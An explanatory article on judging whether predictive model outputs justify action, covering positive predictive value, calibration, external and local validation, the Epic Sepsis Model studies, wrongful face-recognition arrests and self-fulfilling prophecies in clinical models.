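# When a model's output justifies action: validation, decision thresholds and automation bias

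## From a model's output to a decision

A predictive model is a computer program that uses data about a case, such as a patient's blood results or a photograph of a suspect, to estimate something not yet known about it. The estimate has no effect until someone acts on it, as when a doctor starts a treatment, a bank refuses a loan, police make an arrest, or a caseworker closes a file partly or wholly because of it. Whether the estimate is good enough to justify the action is partly a question of statistics and partly a question of how people respond to a computer's answer.

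*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US acute-care hospitals had predictive models in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and the researchers weighted the answers to allow for that. Among hospitals with such models, more than nine in ten used them to predict risks for inpatients, 61% to simplify or automate billing, and fewer than half to recommend treatments.

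The best-known models in policing are face-recognition systems, and several of their errors have led to court cases. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling does not settle the facts of the case. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

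### What a model returns

Some models return a **score**, a number that ranks cases but is not a probability. Face-recognition software, for example, scores how similar two images are, and a score of 100% does not mean that they certainly show the same person. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former casino security guard testified to receiving up to a dozen false matches a day with similarity scores of 100%, sometimes between people who looked nothing alike.

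A **probability** is a stronger claim because it can be checked. If a model gives many patients a 20% risk of falling ill, about one in five of them should fall ill.

A **label** ("malignant", "high risk", "match") usually begins as a score or a probability. Somebody picks a cut-off, called the decision threshold, and every case above it gets the label. A user who sees only the label cannot tell a case just above the threshold from one far above it.

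Large language models return **free text**, such as a summary of the notes or a suggested diagnosis with reasons. This text often contains no number to compare with a threshold, so it needs other tests. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) reserves the usual calculation of clinical usefulness for predicted risks that lead to a specified action, such as further testing or treatment. For free text, it recommends expert evaluation, traceable evidence and checking what happens in the workflow. The measures defined below for the hospital alarm apply to text only after someone has reduced it to a true-or-false claim, such as "this patient has pneumonia".

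### Four uses of an output

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each function to a different degree. The outputs of predictive models mostly enter at the analysis stage or later, and people use them in four ways.

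*Advice* goes to a person who is already handling the case. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data-protection law, gives the example of a tool that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant while the doctor examines it. If the tool errs, a trained person is at least already looking at the lesion.

An *alert* interrupts someone who is busy with something else. Its missed cases are harder to catch than its false alarms, because when it fails to sound, there may be nobody checking the patient for that problem.

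*Sorting a queue* changes who gets attention first. The review *Revolutionizing Acute Stroke Care* covers 29 stroke triage devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2018 and 2024. They check CT scans for bleeding or a blocked vessel so that a specialist can see the urgent cases sooner. A scan that the software wrongly places low in the queue is still read, but possibly too late for a stroke patient.

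With *automatic action*, the model's output takes effect without human review, as when a lender's system rejects every applicant who scores below a cut-off. Partly automatic systems decide most cases alone and require human input in the rest.

The same technology can have different uses. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,482 device listings by their makers' intended use, and a program that reads scans counted as image interpretation if its main output was a finding in the image, or as decision support if it was an alert. FDA draws a similar line in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, but it keeps the same software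 under oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Elsewhere in the guidance, FDA says urgent decisions concern it because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

Users can also slide from one use into another without any change to the software. Osorio alleges that his local police department's policy treats a face match as a source of leads, which makes it advice. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports a similar complaint by Angela Lipps against a detective in Fargo, North Dakota. She alleges that he sought a warrant based on a match alone, although she lived about 1,200 miles from the bank thefts he was investigating and nothing placed her in the state. She spent six months in jail. If her account is right, a tool that police rules class as advice came close to triggering an arrest automatically.

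### One alarm, four cells

An invented example makes the main measures easier to hold on to. A hospital runs an alarm for a dangerous illness (sepsis would do, and hospitals do run real alarms for it). Over some period the hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 300 have the illness. The alarm goes off for 60% of the patients who are ill and stays off for 90% of those who are not. Every patient then falls into one of four cells:

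| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 true alarms | 970 false alarms | 1,150 |
| No alarm | 120 missed | 8,730 correctly left alone | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The **base rate**, or prevalence, is the share of cases in which the condition is present, 300 of 10,000, or 3%. **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the model flags, 180 of 300, or 60%. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 8,730 of 9,700, or 90%. The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 180 of 1,150, or about 16%.

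A doctor who hears the alarm needs the PPV. Sensitivity and specificity start from what is wrong with the patient, which is exactly what the doctor does not know yet. The PPV starts from the alarm, which is all she has. Written out, it is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

and for this alarm 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.097) gives 0.157.

More than eight in ten alarms are wrong, even though the alarm is 90% specific. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness who trigger no alarm, not the share of alarms that are right. These patients outnumber the ill by about 32 to 1, so the 10% of them who do trigger an alarm (970 people) far outnumber the 180 true alarms. For even half of its alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, the alarm would need a specificity of about 98%.

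The same alarm, with the same sensitivity and specificity, can have a very different PPV on another ward. Its PPV is 72% where 30% of patients are ill, but below 2% where 0.3% are ill. A manufacturer therefore cannot quote a single PPV that holds everywhere.

The alarm is still useful. A patient's chance of being ill rises from 3% to about 16% if the alarm sounds, and falls to about 1.4% if it doesn't. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the alarm classifies correctly, is a poor measure of this usefulness. The alarm is 89% accurate, but one that never sounded would be 97% accurate without detecting a single ill patient.

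Doctors make the base-rate mistake too, even when given the figures. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul for *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024). One question gave the prevalence of a hypothetical disease and the accuracy of the test, and asked for the chance of disease after a positive result. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer was 2%. The researchers acknowledge that technical terms may have confused some respondents, but earlier studies also found the error. In those reviewed by *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, clinicians often mistook the sensitivity for the PPV and reached the right answer only about 10% of the time.

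A diagnosis can remain unlikely even after a positive result from a test that seems accurate. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a suspected wrist fracture. Before the CT scan, the patient has a 5% chance of a fracture, and the scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. After a positive scan, the chance is still only about 15%.

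The format of the numbers strongly affects whether people interpret a test result correctly. In the standard teaching problem, which *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* restates, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, the mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false positive. Few people can work out in their heads from these percentages how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, but counts make it much easier. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 healthy women also test positive, so a positive result means cancer in roughly 8 cases out of 103. Ataç and colleagues cite an experiment in which 8% of physicians' estimates were right when they received sensitivity and specificity, and 73% when they received a graphic.

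In everyday use, "false positive rate" can mean either the share of innocent people who set off an alert or the share of alerts that are false. For the hospital alarm, the first is 10% and the second is 84%. In the Reno case, the casino's security director put the system's false positive rate at around 10%, while the former guard put it closer to 50%. The guard was referring to alerts, but the director's figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of.

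### Good ranking, bad probabilities

Sensitivity and specificity describe a model at one threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the alarm catches more of the 300 ill patients but also goes off for more of the 9,700 others. Statisticians judge the underlying score across all thresholds by its **discrimination**, which is how well it ranks true cases above non-cases. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who is not ill. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

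**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the cases scored at 20% turn out positive. A model can rank superbly and still fail this test:

- Model A gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20% and another 1,000 a risk of 2%; 200 and 20 of them fall ill.
- Model B divides every one of those risks by 100, to 0.2% and 0.02%; the same 200 and 20 fall ill.

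Both models rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. Model A is calibrated, but model B's risk estimates are a hundred times too low. A hospital that treats everyone above 10% would treat the first thousand patients under model A and none under model B. Conversely, a model that gives every admission a 3% risk matches the hypothetical hospital's overall rate exactly but does not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

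Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the division by 100 to make this point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and also show a milder example in real data. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women whose data were not used to build it. The AUROC was 0.91, which is high, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied, so its estimates were too low.

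The ADNEX results also show how much a test's PPV depends on the base rate. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, giving a PPV of about 72%. The PPV was this high despite a specificity of only about 64%, far below the hospital alarm's 90%, because 49% of the women tested had a malignant tumour. In the invented hospital, only 3% of patients had the illness.

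Van Calster and colleagues insist that good discrimination and calibration do not show that a model should be used, and that no AUROC is high enough to justify calling a model "useful". A 16% chance of a dangerous illness is ample reason for a nurse to take a second set of measurements. It is a weaker reason to give a drug with serious side effects, and a 16% chance would be far too weak to justify an arrest. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

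A hospital deciding what to do about its alarm has three questions to answer. Is the output accurate for its own patients, at their base rate, and not just where the developers built the model? Is the output strong enough to justify this action, given the harm that a false alarm and a missed case would each do? Does the person responsible for checking the output really check it? Most safeguards rely on a nurse, detective or caseworker to catch the machine's mistakes, but people are prone to automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence.

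## Testing accuracy where the model will be used

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm starts with the developer's accuracy figures. These were measured on other patients, usually in other hospitals and some years earlier. The hospital can check the figures in stages, each under conditions closer to those on its own wards.

### From the developer's data to the hospital's own

In **internal validation**, developers test a model on patients from the same source as those they built it on. Five-fold cross-validation, a common method, splits the data into five parts, builds the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served once as the test. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) describes internal validation as a check on reproducibility and overfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its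 own data and does worse on new patients from the same hospital. Internal validation cannot catch a peculiarity that runs through the whole dataset. If doctors at the developer's hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis, the model will learn that the order predicts sepsis, and the pattern will hold in all five parts of the data.

**External validation** tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place or period. Testing it on patients from a later year at the same hospital shows whether accuracy has held up despite changes in treatment and record-keeping. Testing it at another hospital shows whether accuracy also holds up with different patients, laboratories and habits. Accuracy usually drops. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* compared published external tests of cardiovascular models with the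 developers' original results and found that discrimination was lower by a median of 11%. The loss was about 4% where the new patients closely resembled the original ones and 17% where they resembled them only distantly.

The same researchers ran 158 tests of their own and found that predicted risks were typically off by half the average risk. For a condition that 10% of patients develop, that is an error of about five percentage points, which can easily move a patient across a treatment threshold. For example, guidelines recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 7.5% according to a standard set of equations. Those equations overestimated risk in several populations, so doctors who followed the guidelines may have treated many people whose true risk was below 7.5%.

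**Local validation** is the same test run at the hospital that will use the model. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the test data should match the patients and setting of intended use, and contain only what staff would know at the moment of prediction. A model meant for use before surgery, for example, cannot use measurements from the operating theatre. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, call the difference between the setting of a test and the setting of use the "validation gap". A local test narrows this gap but often includes few patients. With 300 ill patients, the invented hospital can estimate its alarm's sensitivity of 60% to within about 6 percentage points either way, while a hospital with 30 would have a margin of about 18 points.

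In a **silent run**, the model scores current patients, and the software stores the scores without showing them to staff. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a stored record may list a blood result under the time the nurse drew the sample, even though the result reached the computer an hour later. A test on that record could then use a result that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what a silent run should check, including missing data, delays, calibration, accuracy in subgroups and how often patients are of a kind the model was not built for. The hospital also learns how many alarms to expect per shift before staff have to respond to them.

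A silent run also keeps the model's scores from influencing the outcome data, because staff don't see them. A live alarm can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the alarm look correct. But hiding the scores also means that a silent run cannot show how staff would react to the alarms or whether patients would do better.

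*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide differences in what researchers call them and how they report them. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden leads an international project to write such guidance and wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

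At every stage, the tester needs to measure discrimination, calibration and performance at the intended threshold, but how much each matters depends on what staff will see. A doctor who reads "20% risk" on a screen needs probabilities that are calibrated across the whole range. Riley and colleagues recommend plotting predicted against observed risk because a model can be right on average but badly wrong for the patients at highest risk. A nurse who only hears an alarm depends on the sensitivity and PPV at one cut-off, so the model behind it may be useful even if it is poorly calibrated.

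### The first Epic Sepsis Model

All these measures compare the model's output with a record of who was ill, and that record can be wrong. The best-documented case is a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software had about 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025. Epic released the first version of the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The alarm scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

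In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At a score of 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the alarm went off during 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons why the model was less accurate than Epic had claimed. Epic had taken its outcome labels from billing codes, so a patient counted as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Billing practice varies between hospitals and even between departments, so the codes are a poor record of who had the disease. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics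 or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

The two AUROCs thus measure different things. Singh objected that Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, but he did not call its analysis wrong. His explanation fits a result from another hospital, where researchers identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version of the model, at the top of Epic's range. This evidence is only suggestive, because the hospitals differed as well as the definitions of sepsis.

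A related fault was that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so the score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed treatment for a suspected infection. Statisticians call this leakage because information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it. Leakage raises the AUROC in a test but makes the alarm less useful on the ward, because the doctor already suspects an infection. The standard check is to discard every prediction made after treatment began and recalculate the AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that did this for version 1, in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance.

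Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that in the Michigan example the alarm would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

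A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, so the objection is fair as far as PPV goes. But it would also have lowered the sensitivity below 33%, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which covers all thresholds. A better argument for the model is the 183 patients who had sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics and had set off the alarm. However, the hospital would have had to respond to alarms in about 38 stays for each of them.

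*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1, covering more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65, which suggests that Michigan was not an unusually bad site. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

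### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a different kind of model, built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). For each system, they found the score at which the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results at those scores.

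| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The invented hospital's alarm has a PPV of 16%, which is well within the range of these. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, has the best AUROC and specificity but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common among its patients.

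The row of scores matters most to a hospital about to install the model. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, in Atlanta, but would catch fewer in Michigan, where the threshold has to be 14 to catch 60%. A fifth hospital could not choose its threshold from this table and would have to run the model on its own patients.

Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14% on the same patients. Some of that advantage may come from the study's set-up, because version 2's alerts were live while version 1 ran silently. A live alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy, although the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but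 the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. For the same reason, a hospital that goes live without a silent run may be unable to do one later.

The figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share in Michigan. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. An early warning could have done little for people who were already septic on arrival, but a hospital should know that the alarm does not cover them.

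Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine Boston-area hospitals. They had retrained it on patients from the previous year, and they evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to rate hospitals, 0.89 under the common research definition, which the model was trained on, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. At every cut-off, however, PPV was highest under the research definition, which counted more than twice as many patients as septic as Medicare's did. A hospital comparing two products by AUROC therefore first has to check that the developers defined the disease in the same way.

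The leakage seems largely to be gone. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC hardly changed. But under the research definition, it fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Calibration was still relatively poor, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Few patients reached very high scores, and even among those who did, fewer than half had sepsis.

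The overall AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to tell apart from septic patients. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, and the second figure is more relevant to a ward nurse.

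### Counting stays or counting predictions

Version 2 produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week has nearly 700. Most published tests reduce these to one number per stay, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, shows how much the result depends on this choice. The team ran version 2 silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis.

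The first analysis counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one.

Then they counted each prediction separately. Every hour, starting with the second hour after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. For the same patients and model, the average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

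A single patient in the invented hospital shows how this can happen. Suppose the alarm checks her once an hour for 40 hours, after which she falls ill. It goes off at 10 of the 40 checks, 2 of them in the last eight hours, and her nurse would go to the bedside each time. If her stay is counted as one case, it contributes one true alarm and no errors. If each check is counted separately, with an eight-hour horizon, her stay contributes 2 true alarms, 8 false alarms that came too early and 6 checks at which the alarm should have sounded but did not.

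Tuttle and colleagues describe a second distortion, caused by length of stay. At Tufts, the median stay was under five hours for patients without sepsis and almost seven days for those with it. A patient who goes home after five hours has little time to set off a false alarm, so counting by stay makes the model look good at recognising patients who would soon leave. The hourly count removes this advantage because it compares only patients still in hospital at the same hour.

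Many hospitals mute an alarm for a while after it goes off, to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alarms for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and the muting then silences later alarms that would have been correct. Muting doesn't change the model's scores, so the fall comes from how the hospital uses them. The fall may also overstate the harm, since a nurse who went to the bedside nine hours before onset has had some warning, even if the alarm is counted as false in the hourly analysis.

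The four-site study also calculated AUROCs by prediction, and they fell much less than at Tufts. With a 12-hour horizon, they ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 by stay. Mass General Brigham's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.84 with the same eight-hour horizon as at Tufts, so the horizon is unlikely to explain why Tufts dropped to 0.62. Tufts may have dropped further because its hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate hourly AUROCs, or both. Nobody has yet used the hourly method to compare the retrained and original versions, which would show how much each difference contributes.

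The studies agree far more closely on false alarms. Counting each prediction separately, the four-site study found a PPV of 3% to 5% with a 12-hour horizon. Staff would have to respond to or silence 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis that began within that time. The PPV at Tufts was 4%. If any later sepsis in the same stay counts as a hit, the four-site PPV rises to 13% to 26%, and the number of alarms per case falls to between 4 and 8.

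The choice between per-stay and per-prediction accuracy figures depends on what action an alarm triggers. If an alarm puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the per-stay figures are a reasonable guide. If each alarm sends a nurse to the bedside, the hospital should plan with the per-prediction figures.

### Whether a model needs external validation

Most clinical models are never tested this thoroughly. In a 2017 literature search, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* found no external validation for 58% of 1,382 cardiovascular models. Newer reviews of other fields found similar or worse results. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* found external tests for 46% of models, but these were concentrated on a few models, one of which had 16 validation studies in 10 countries. In *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring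 Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, which covers gestational diabetes, only 12 of 103 models had an external test. Nine of those 12 tests used later patients from the same centre, and none of them was done by independent researchers.

Alpers and Westphal searched the abstracts of papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Only 13.9% of the 2025 abstracts (604 of 4,354) described an external validation, though that was a higher share than in any earlier year. They counted by keywords, so the figure is approximate. They also read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation and found that 19% only mentioned it as future work.

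In *Don't be misled*, la Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues encourage external validation studies but argue that one is often neither sufficient nor required before a model is used. Some models need several, while others need none. They also argue that nobody should treat an external validation as permission to put a model into practice.

Four health systems tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model and arrived at four different thresholds, so the next hospital could not take its own threshold from even a large, careful external study. Testing at other hospitals is also not enough to make a test good. If Epic had tried version 1 in 50 more hospitals and labelled the patients by billing codes each time, it might have confirmed its AUROC at every one. The Michigan test exposed the problem because the researchers chose their own definition of sepsis and removed the scores that came after treatment.

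The claim that external validation is not always required is easiest to accept for a model that a hospital builds from its own records and uses only on its own patients. Testing that model on last year's patients, followed by a silent run, gives better evidence about its intended use than testing it in another city. The argument also applies to commercial products that are retrained locally. Once Mass General Brigham has retrained version 2 on 250,000 of its own encounters, the model it runs differs somewhat from the one Tufts tested.

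External tests are still useful. A hospital that has to choose between products before it can run any of them has little other evidence, and good results in several unlike places make another good result more likely. Some models do stay accurate at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke University's hospitals at four emergency department sites of a community health system, and the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all of them. Epic's model does best in emergency departments too, so the result may not extend to the wards. For a product built elsewhere, a local test is the most important one, with an outcome definition that the hospital's own clinicians accept.

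### When the output is free text

Before testing a language model that reads the notes and writes "findings suggest early sepsis", the hospital has to decide which phrases count as an alarm. Whether "sepsis cannot be excluded" counts can affect sensitivity and specificity as much as a change of cut-off would. Two clinicians should classify the answers separately, without knowing how the patients fared, because a reader who knows that a patient became septic is more likely to read an ambiguous sentence as a warning.

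A model asked for a percentage will generate one as it generates any other text, so the hospital still has to check its calibration, as with any other score. Another method is to give the model the same case 20 times and count how often it names sepsis. These counts can be used to rank patients and calculate an AUROC, but 15 mentions out of 20 can't be treated as a 75% risk until someone has compared such counts with outcomes.

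A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded and how the notes are ordered. For example, "Does this patient have sepsis?" and "Could this patient have sepsis?" may get different answers about the same notes. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model with the instructions, settings and documents used in the test. If staff will type their own questions, a test with one carefully written question overstates how well the tool will do. A fairer test uses questions that staff have asked, and reports how often the answer changes when a question is reworded but means the same thing.

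Leakage is harder to keep out of text than out of a table of measurements. Dutta and colleagues expect that future sepsis models may improve by using language models to extract information from notes, including a clinician's suspicion of infection. This could well raise the AUROC, but it could also bring back the fault of version 1, because a note that says "possible sepsis, cultures sent" already contains the doctor's conclusion. As with version 1, the remedy is to retest the model using only notes written before anyone suspected infection.

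The results of a silent run apply to the model the hospital tested, but the provider of a language model can replace it without changing the product name. Comparing overall accuracy before and after the change is not enough, because two versions that are each right in about 90% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make mistakes on different patients. A hospital can ask for a fixed version and for notice of changes. It can also keep a set of its own cases, rerun them after each change, and compare the answers patient by patient.

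That private set also helps against contaminated benchmarks. Developers train language models on text that may include published examination questions and case reports along with the answers. A high score on such material can reflect memory instead of diagnostic skill, and outsiders often cannot check what was in the training data. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by testing on unpublished cases from its own records that are more recent than the model's training data, as long as it does not send them to a provider that may train on them.

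## Testing whether acting on the output does good

A hospital can test its alarm as thoroughly as Mass General Brigham tested Epic's and still not know whether responding to it helps patients. An accurate model identifies patients likely to fall ill or die. The decision to act depends on how much acting would change their chances, and the patients at highest risk are not always the ones it would help most.

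### High risk and large benefit

Suppose the invented hospital also has a model that estimates each patient's risk of dying. The hospital has 100 intensive-care places to offer over the year, and two groups of 100 patients each could use them.

| | Deaths on the ward | Deaths in intensive care | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Moderate risk | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Most patients in the first group have advanced cancer or several failing organs, and intensive care can rarely save them. The model ranks the two groups correctly, and its estimates of 60% and 20% are exactly right for patients who stay on the ward. But giving the places to the higher-risk group saves 2 lives, while giving them to the lower-risk group saves 10. A more accurate model of risk on the ward would not help, because the hospital needs to know how much intensive care would lower each patient's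 risk.

A risk model often estimates neither a patient's risk with treatment nor their risk without it. It learns from old records, so it predicts what happens under past practice, when doctors treated some patients and not others. If doctors always treated a certain kind of patient immediately and few of those patients died, the model will give similar patients a low risk. A doctor who delays treatment because of that low estimate would withhold the treatment that kept the risk low.

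Risk and benefit often rise together. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one. It then makes sense to treat the people at highest risk first. But whether the drug prevents the same proportion at every level of risk is a fact about the drug, which testing the model cannot confirm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment option, or the difference between those outcomes. These models are harder to build from ordinary records because doctors choose whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients differ in other ways too.

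### Predictions that change the outcome

Once staff act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

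In an invented example, the centre at first gives everyone radiotherapy, and 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, compared with 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours would survive that long. The new rule withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre would then see 60 survivors in the slow-growing group and 20 in the fast-growing group.

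Because of the rule, 20 fewer patients survive to six months, yet the model now appears to perform better. When a model has only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Before the rule, 60 of the 100 survivors were in the group with the better forecast, and 60 of the 100 patients who died were in the other, so the AUROC was 0.60. Afterwards, the shares are 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, so the AUROC is 0.71. It rises because the rule lowered survival only in the group with the worse forecast, which widened the difference between the groups.

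Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. In their simulations, it arose even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. The cancer centre is hypothetical, but some real scores have a similar purpose, such as the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer. Doctors use it to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, assuming that aggressive treatment would be futile. If that assumption is wrong, deaths that result from withholding treatment will make the score look accurate.

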